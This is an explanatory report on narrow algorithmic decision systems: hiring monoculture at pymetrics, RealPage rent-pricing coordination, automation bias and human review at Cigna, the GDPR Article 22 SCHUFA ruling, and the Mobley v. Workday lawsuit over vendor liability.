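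Candidates receive an average of two wrongful rejections whether the ten employers make independent errors or share a model. If the errors are independent, most candidates receive one to three and still have several other chances, but if the employers share a model, one candidate in five is wrongly rejected by all ten and the rest by none. Each employer would measure a 20% error rate in both cases, so it would not notice the difference if it checked only its own decisions.

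Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring where by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example above, this ratio is almost two million. In experiments on research datasets, they found that training systems on the same data reliably made them more likely to fail the same people. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

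### A test on real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score below 0.5 are labelled "do not recommend", and employers are then likely to reject them without reading their applications.

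Most of the employers did not share exactly the same model. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect a person's applications throughout that period.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The table compares outcomes for people who made several applications with a rough calculation that assumes each application independently had a 41.8% chance of not being recommended.

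| Positions applied for | Share not recommended for any | Rough share if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rate for each position. They found that, for every number of applications submitted, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent. They then looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, probably only some of which used screening software. In that experiment, the rate of rejection everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

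This is good evidence that one vendor's recommendations are correlated, but weaker evidence that its errors are correlated. The economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten employers who judged them independently and accurately would also tend to reject the same people. The pymetrics data do not measure how well any applicant would have done the job. People who find work also stop applying, so weak candidates are probably overrepresented among those who reach ten applications.

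In a simulation that addresses part of this problem, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then limited each applicant to positions that were plausible given where similar people had applied. With that limit, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. For most people, a shared vendor would make the search longer but would not permanently exclude them.

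The study also found that a vendor's averages can hide problems at particular employers. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, above the 80% that US regulators use as a warning level. But in 10.6% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 80% by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

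### Whether sharing leaves more people out

In the ten-employer example, each employer decides without regard to how many places it has to fill. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the number of jobs is usually fixed. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one ranking or 90. An applicant who comes second at the first employer may well come first at the next, because the person above her has already been hired.

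They also dispute that a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole social group. A shared algorithm that is extremely biased against a group will exclude that group everywhere, while a mixture might not. But sharing an algorithm without such bias guarantees that no group is shut out entirely, whereas a mixture could still shut one out by bad luck. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on what is known about the algorithms.

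The argument is persuasive for a single round of hiring, but less so over several rounds. Suppose three candidates compete for two one-year jobs each year, so one candidate is left without a job each time. With a shared ranking that never changes, the same person is left out every year, and each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person. With new independent rankings each year, a given candidate's chance of being left out three years running is one in 27.

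It also applies less well where places are not limited. A lender can approve every applicant it considers safe, and a public agency can pay everyone who qualifies. If all lenders or agencies use a model that wrongly marks someone as a risk, nobody else gains the loan or benefit that person loses, so the one-in-five figure is more realistic there than in hiring.

### Whether sharing leads to worse choices

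Sharing an algorithm can also harm the employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm more accurate than either firm's own ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, both firms will choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

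A small example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's recruiter works out the true order with probability 0.5 and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm does the same but finds the true order with probability 0.53. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
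|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 6.354 | 6.310 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.473 | 6.325 |

Each firm gets a better result from the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They end up with 6.325 each, when they could have had 6.354 each by using their own recruiters. The recruiters do better because they judge candidates independently. If the first firm's recruiter overlooks the best candidate, the second firm's may spot her, whereas a second firm using the same faulty ranking takes the next name on it.

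The loss in this example is tiny, and both firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it finds the true order more than about 54% of the time. A shared system is therefore more likely to help the more it improves on the accuracy of the judgements it replaces. Other models also suggest that the losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms take account of what their competitors will do instead of all interviewing the top scorers.

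Sharing an algorithm has practical advantages too. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome. They add that a vendor could, in principle, keep the benefit of several opinions by combining many different algorithms into one ranking, but they are unsure whether this is feasible. Both advantages depend on someone looking for errors and correcting them for every client.

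Human recruiters also make mistakes and discriminate. The experiment with fictitious applicants found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7% of positions. But recruiters' mistakes appear to vary more from one employer to another, so a rejected applicant has a better chance elsewhere. The pymetrics models only have to return a score to cause harm, so autonomy would add nothing to it. Generality could spread the harm beyond hiring. If one general-purpose model screened job applicants, tenants and borrowers, a person it misjudged might be refused a flat and a loan as well as a job.

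### Competing landlords with the same adviser

A shared system can also cause harm when its recommendations are accurate. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, and later added six large landlords to the case.

According to the complaint, landlords gave RealPage private information, including the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay and how many flats were empty. RealPage's software used that information to recommend rents to other landlords, including direct competitors. The government also alleged that the software had features that limited rent cuts, that landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically, and that RealPage's advisers encouraged landlords to follow its prices.

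To see why this could raise rents, suppose a landlord charges $2,000 a month for each of its 100 flats and is considering a cut to $1,950. Its monthly income depends on what its rivals do.

| | Rivals stay at $2,000 | Rivals cut to $1,950 |
|---|---|---|
| **Landlord stays at $2,000** | $190,000 (95 flats let) | $184,000 (92 flats let) |
| **Landlord cuts to $1,950** | $195,000 (100 flats let) | $189,150 (97 flats let) |

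A landlord acting alone should cut its rent whatever its rivals do. The same is true for every landlord, so they should all cut, and tenants then pay $50 less. But if a landlord expects its rivals to follow the same advice as it does, the only realistic outcomes are that everyone stays at $2,000 or everyone cuts, and it earns $850 more if everyone stays. The landlords never have to speak to each other, because they all get their advice from the vendor.

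The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that coordination through pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the increase at about $25 a month. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster in good times and lowered them faster in bad times, so some of the change in rents came from better information about demand.

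RealPage denied wrongdoing. It argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software sometimes recommended lower rents, and that high rents came from a shortage of housing. It also said that using combined, anonymised data had reduced vacancies and made the market more competitive. The argument that landlords could reject recommendations carries limited weight, because a recommendation can change the rent a landlord starts from even if the landlord then adjusts it.

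In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that contained no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. It would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. The company could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and could not use that data to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or brought competitors' prices into line, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage could still sell automated pricing, but with restrictions on the data that let one landlord's position influence another's rent.

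Before RealPage's software existed, landlords' staff phoned nearby buildings to ask what they were charging, but the answers were incomplete, soon out of date and not always honest. The software could collect figures from thousands of buildings every day and turn them directly into prices.

More autonomy might have made a central vendor unnecessary. In a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, separate pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being told to collude. The programs could only set prices, so even this collusion did not require general AI.

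## Does a human decision-maker keep such systems in check?

In most of these cases a person could have stepped in. A recruiter could have read an application the software did not recommend, and a landlord could have rejected a suggested rent. Narrow systems get low ratings for autonomy partly because a person makes the final decision, and deployers often point to that person when critics ask about errors.

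Many governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how public bodies should use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the research available at the time that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask.

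### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them and check less for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, such as when a claims handler pays a fraudulent claim that the software did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it, such as when software gives an applicant a low score and a recruiter rejects her even though her CV fits the job.

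Experience does not prevent people from trusting these systems too much. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed about three times as many were correct as really were. Green also cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training, even when researchers had told people to verify the system's output. Explanations of the output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

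Newer tools have not removed the problem. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others averaged 85%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial was small. It also had no group working without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

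Advice can also change a decision when the decision-maker doesn't fully defer to it. Judges, law students and members of the public took part in experiments with simulated court cases, and those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge who sees such a score may believe it made no difference.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an insurer's software recommends rejecting a claim for water damage, and a claims handler has to approve the rejection. To check the recommendation properly, she needs enough time to read the file, access to the customer's photographs and letters as well as the software's score, and some idea of what the score leaves out. She also needs the authority to pay the claim anyway, and it must not count against her if she does so or if she works more slowly than colleagues who accept every recommendation.

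None of the policies Green examined defines "meaningful" oversight precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. A deployer can formally allow reviewers to disagree and still set them a target of 300 files a day, which leaves less than two minutes per file in an eight-hour day.

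Some systems also determine what the reviewer sees. A recruiter can read the top-ranked applications carefully and still miss one that the system wrongly ranked too low for her to reach. To check the ranking, someone would have to read a sample of the applications near the bottom.

### Cigna's doctors

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

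The system, known as PXDX, relies on a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software compares claims with the list and flags any that do not match. According to former employees, a doctor then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 74 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

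The doctors had the formal authority to disagree, but they lacked most of the other things a reviewer needs. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. ProPublica later reported similar pressure on other kinds of review, in an article republished by PNHP, a campaign group of US doctors. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time, and the company threatened to dismiss her.

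Executives had effectively decided which claims to deny earlier, when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that can help identify nerve damage. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it, and those claims could then be denied without any doctor changing their mind about a patient.

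Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, Nick van Terheyden, who was himself a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If that estimate held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would have stood without further review.

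Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called the claim that doctors could reject claims without examining them "incorrect". It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. When members of Cigna's health plans sued over PXDX in California, the company called their case "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reported.

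An average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a medical file, so any accuracy the denials had must have come from the list. ProPublica's figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Some of the tests may have been unnecessary, and nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims the system approved.

### Overriding the right cases

A reviewer who often disagrees with the software does not necessarily improve its decisions. In several parts of the United States, judges receive a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Studies that Green reviewed found that judges often overrode recommendations for release and so detained more people. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

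The effect of a review depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors but also spoils 5% of the correct results.

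| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The same reviewer helps a great deal when the software is poor but gets in the way when it is good. In the second row she changes 85 decisions out of 1,000, which looks conscientious, but she leaves slightly more errors than she found. Some official guidance treats a low rate of disagreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. That sign is useful in cases like Cigna's, but a deployer that relied on it alone could meet the standard by having staff overturn decisions at random.

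The table counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. A reviewer who adds 49 small overpayments and prevents eight unlawful debts may have done more good than harm. The table also assumes that she stays equally alert, although people probably check less carefully when the software is nearly always right.

Green adds that oversight can shift blame onto the person with the least power. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work and the technology companies blamed the officers. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had more control over whether the force used the system.

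Green would therefore make public agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, give evidence that staff can oversee it effectively, and get public approval. An agency could do this fairly easily for a few important systems, but it would be a lot of work for a department that runs hundreds.

### When people and software do better together

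Some of the evidence is encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. It probably helped that the screeners hear the allegation itself, which the score does not take into account.

The broadest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, which fits the arithmetic in the table. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions, though only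 about a tenth of them came from creative tasks.

Organisations often buy narrow software because vendors say it predicts more accurately than staff do, and these averages are discouraging for such cases. If the vendor's claim is true, staff will find it hard to tell which predictions to reject. They are more likely to help if they know something the software does not, such as that a claimant has just left hospital.

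Human oversight also depends on how the work is designed. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Their first judgement was then independent, and a disagreement with the algorithm gave them a reason to look again.

A good example from practice is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest risk. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

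The trial shows that a hospital can save a great deal of specialists' time without having them merely sign off on the software's results. At least one radiologist still looked at every scan, and the software picked out the difficult ones for extra attention. Cigna's software also sorted cases, but the doctors gave the flagged ones almost no attention. Radiologists also find out from further tests whether a suspected cancer was real, feedback that recruiters rarely get. The trial did not test the software alone, so it does not prove that radiologists and software together do better than either alone.

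### When a score is already a decision

Courts have disagreed about how much it matters that a system only advises. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. It relied on the judges' discretion, and upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed it anyway. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove its influence.

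The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a stricter view of credit scores in a ruling on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

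The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer failed to get credit because of a SCHUFA score. He asked the company to explain the logic behind the score and to erase his data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

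The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Here, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as only a step before the decision would create "a lacuna in legal protection". The agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say its decision was not solely automated. The bank would also usually be unable to explain a score that another company had calculated.

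Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. But the ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

The legal test depends on what the recipient does with the advice, which weakens the defence that a system only advises. The same score could count as a decision at one lender and not at another. Suppose one lender refuses 97% of applicants below a cut-off without opening their files, while another has staff read every file and refuses 60%. The first lender draws strongly on the score, but the second may not. Vendors cannot easily tell how each client uses the score, even though their own legal duties now depend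 on it.

A high rate of agreement is not conclusive either. A careful loan officer might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because nearly all of them are unable to repay. A better test would be to give loan officers identical files with different scores and see how often their decisions change.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could also apply when a vendor's software does not recommend a job applicant and the employer then rejects the application unread. But the ruling was about credit, and later cases would have to settle how far it extends. It fits rent-setting software less well, because that software prices a flat rather than scoring a person.

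Even where Article 22 applies, its remedy may have the same weaknesses as other human review. People subject to a decision under the contract or consent exception can ask for human intervention, but they have to know that they can, and they have usually suffered the consequences by the time they ask. The reviewer may also defer to the original score.

### Changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, and it would make the contract exception easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender, for example, would no longer have to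 show that only a machine could make the decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

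The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR amendments on research, sensitive data and breach notices but does not mention Article 22. The Council may have dropped the change to that article, or the short summary may have left it out. The position is not yet law. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission.

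The UK, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply to a British insurer whose staff approved rejections in batches without reading them.

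## Who controls these systems?

In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency and the bank could each say that the other had made the decision. Hiring software can divide control among even more parties. An employer may buy its screening tool from a vendor, which built it on another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers.

Control over such a tool consists of several powers, and usually no single organisation holds them all. Someone sets the tool's objective, someone chooses its training data and, if it screens applications, someone picks the score below which nobody reads an application. Others may decide when the software changes, what it costs, who may use it and who can read its logs.

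### One hiring tool from the cloud to the applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain ranks applicants for warehouse jobs with a tool that a vendor built on a general-purpose model. The vendor sends each application to the model's developer and rents servers from a cloud provider to run the rest of the tool. The table shows a plausible division of control, although contracts differ.

| | Can decide | Can see | Can refuse |
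|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud provider** | The price of computing, and which services it offers | How much computing the vendor uses, but not normally what applicants wrote | To host a vendor that breaks its terms |
| **Model developer** | The model's training data, updates, price and permitted uses | The vendor's requests, within limits set by contract, but not who gets hired | Access to the model or to newer versions |
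| **Software vendor** | What the score measures, any extra training data, the default threshold, and which logs to keep | Scores at all its clients, but often not how the people they hired performed | To explain the scoring, or to change it for one client |
| **Employer** | Whether to switch the tool on, the job criteria, and the threshold it applies | Its own applicants and their scores, but not the training data | To buy the tool, renew the contract or follow the scores |
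| **Recruiter** | Which applications to open and whom to interview | The ranking and the applications she opens | A recommendation, if her targets leave time |
| **Applicant** | Whether to apply, and what to write | The advert and the outcome, but often not the score | To apply, which means giving up the job |

The supermarket writes the job description, but the vendor helps set the system's objective because it has to turn "reliable people with warehouse experience" into something a program can score. If the vendor treats gaps between jobs as a sign of unreliability, people who took time off to care for a parent will rank lower. The supermarket may never have wanted that, and may not know about it.

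Updates can also move a decision away from the employer. Suppose the supermarket reads only applications that score above 70, and scores follow a bell curve with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 15. About 300 of every 1,000 applicants pass. The model's developer then releases a new version that scores the same applications four points lower on average. Only about 210 pass, though nobody at the supermarket has changed the threshold. The vendor could prevent this by testing each new version on old applications and adjusting the scale, but the supermarket has to trust the vendor to do so.

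*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes arrangements like this as chains of interdependent organisations connected by flows of data. Each organisation can see only part of the way along the chain, a limit the paper calls its "accountability horizon". The supermarket knows its vendor but may not know whose model the vendor uses, and the model's developer may not know that the supermarket is involved.

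Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) ask in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* whom regulators should hold responsible. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models. The companies that adapt a model to a particular job are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the product understands the setting best, but it may never hear about faults its suppliers have found. Suppliers may keep these faults confidential or not realise they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when several companies' components work together.

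Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would place more responsibility on large suppliers.

Their main concern is autonomous agents. They think responsibility is clearer when software only presents information and a person decides, because the organisation can train its staff not to approve everything automatically. Such training is less reassuring for a hiring tool, because it might make a recruiter more careful, but she cannot learn from it that the vendor penalises career gaps.

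### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be legally responsible for screening done on its clients' behalf. Workday sells software for managing staff, payroll and purchasing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there.

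The federal laws he relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The court dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* explains. He then added the theories that Workday was an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer".

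Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning was:

1. The statutes define an "employer" to include any agent of an employer.
2. An outside company can be an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform.
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing who goes forward are functions of that kind.
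4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's clients handed those functions to its software.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue a client for intentional discrimination unless the client knew about the screening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable in such a case.

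She also explained why the theory would not make most software companies liable. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Whether a vendor is an agent depends on the function the employer delegates, regardless of whether a person or a program performs it. A vendor could therefore be liable for a narrow tool with almost no autonomy.

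Some products will be hard to place on either side of that line. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from a job advert and an application, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday could reasonably say that the employer chose the skills, but the software still determines whether "ran a stockroom for six years" counts as inventory management. A recruiter who reads only the "strong" matches has left that decision to the software.

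Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the employment agency theory. She let Mobley continue with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. She was deciding only whether his allegations, if true, could support a case. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### How many applicants the case could cover

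In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin allowed the lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join the age claim. She reasoned that all of them shared the central question of whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage. Employers might weigh the system's results differently, but the applicants had allegedly all competed on unequal terms.

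Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) reports that, according to Workday, employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The company thought the group covered by the lawsuit could include hundreds of millions of people. The 1.1 billion figure includes rejections where a recruiter read the application and no AI feature was switched on.

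By October 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined a lawsuit alleging that Workday's AI software discriminates, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Even if only 100 million people were eligible to join, that would be about one in 6,700. The number who joined depends on who received notice and chose to respond, so it is a poor measure of how many people the software affected.

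The case widened in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law from people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Workday did not dispute that it designed, maintained and controlled the tools from its California headquarters, HR Dive reported. Its lawyers had argued that California law should not govern a Texan's application to a Texas employer, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Under Lin's reasoning, applicants may be able to rely on the law where the vendor runs the tool as well as the law where they would have worked.

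The judge also let one plaintiff continue with a claim that the software screened her out because of patterns linked to medical leave and treatment, but rejected, on procedural grounds, an attempt to add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

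### Workday's defence

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring the remaining claims on behalf of much larger groups. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its clients, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Besides Candidate Skills Match, their case covers Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds earlier applicants for new vacancies.

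Workday filed its answer on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main points:

- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine whether Workday acted as an agent job by job.
- Two different companies built the three features, using different data, and each client switches them on and configures them.
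- For the overwhelming majority of people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

The comparison of employers seriously weakens any plaintiff's case that rests mainly on a long list of rejections. Fewer than one in five of those employers had switched on a challenged feature, and people who submit hundreds of applications receive many rejections from employers that use no AI. But the comparison does not show that the tools are fair. The declarations come from people who were mostly rejected everywhere, so they would look alike even if the tools reduced older applicants' chances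 from, say, 10% to 7%. Finding a difference of that size would require the ages, qualifications and results of many applicants, including successful ones.

Workday and its clients can obtain such evidence much more easily than applicants can. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make it hand over the testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the confidentiality of legal advice protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. Companies might test less if every result could be used against them in court, but when the data stays confidential, applicants cannot check a vendor's assurances against the tests behind them.

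Workday's customers can switch a hiring feature off or ignore its results, but they don't control how it judges a CV. This is in some tension with the company's statement to ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". A customer that cannot inspect the method may also find it hard to know when to ignore the results.

Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027 on Workday's requests that she refuse the larger classes and break up the existing age group. If she breaks up the group, Workday wants the court to dismiss the claims of the people who joined it but leave them free to sue individually. Few probably would, because a case about one rejected application is expensive to prove and may be worth little. Whether they can sue together could therefore matter almost as much as the law on agents.

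### When a supplier withdraws access

A supplier may be able to stop a product from working even if it cannot choose any individual result. Cursor, a coding tool, offers its users models from several developers. It depends on outside suppliers much as a CV-ranking tool does, though it is not a narrow system in the same way.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI would not supply future models in the meantime.

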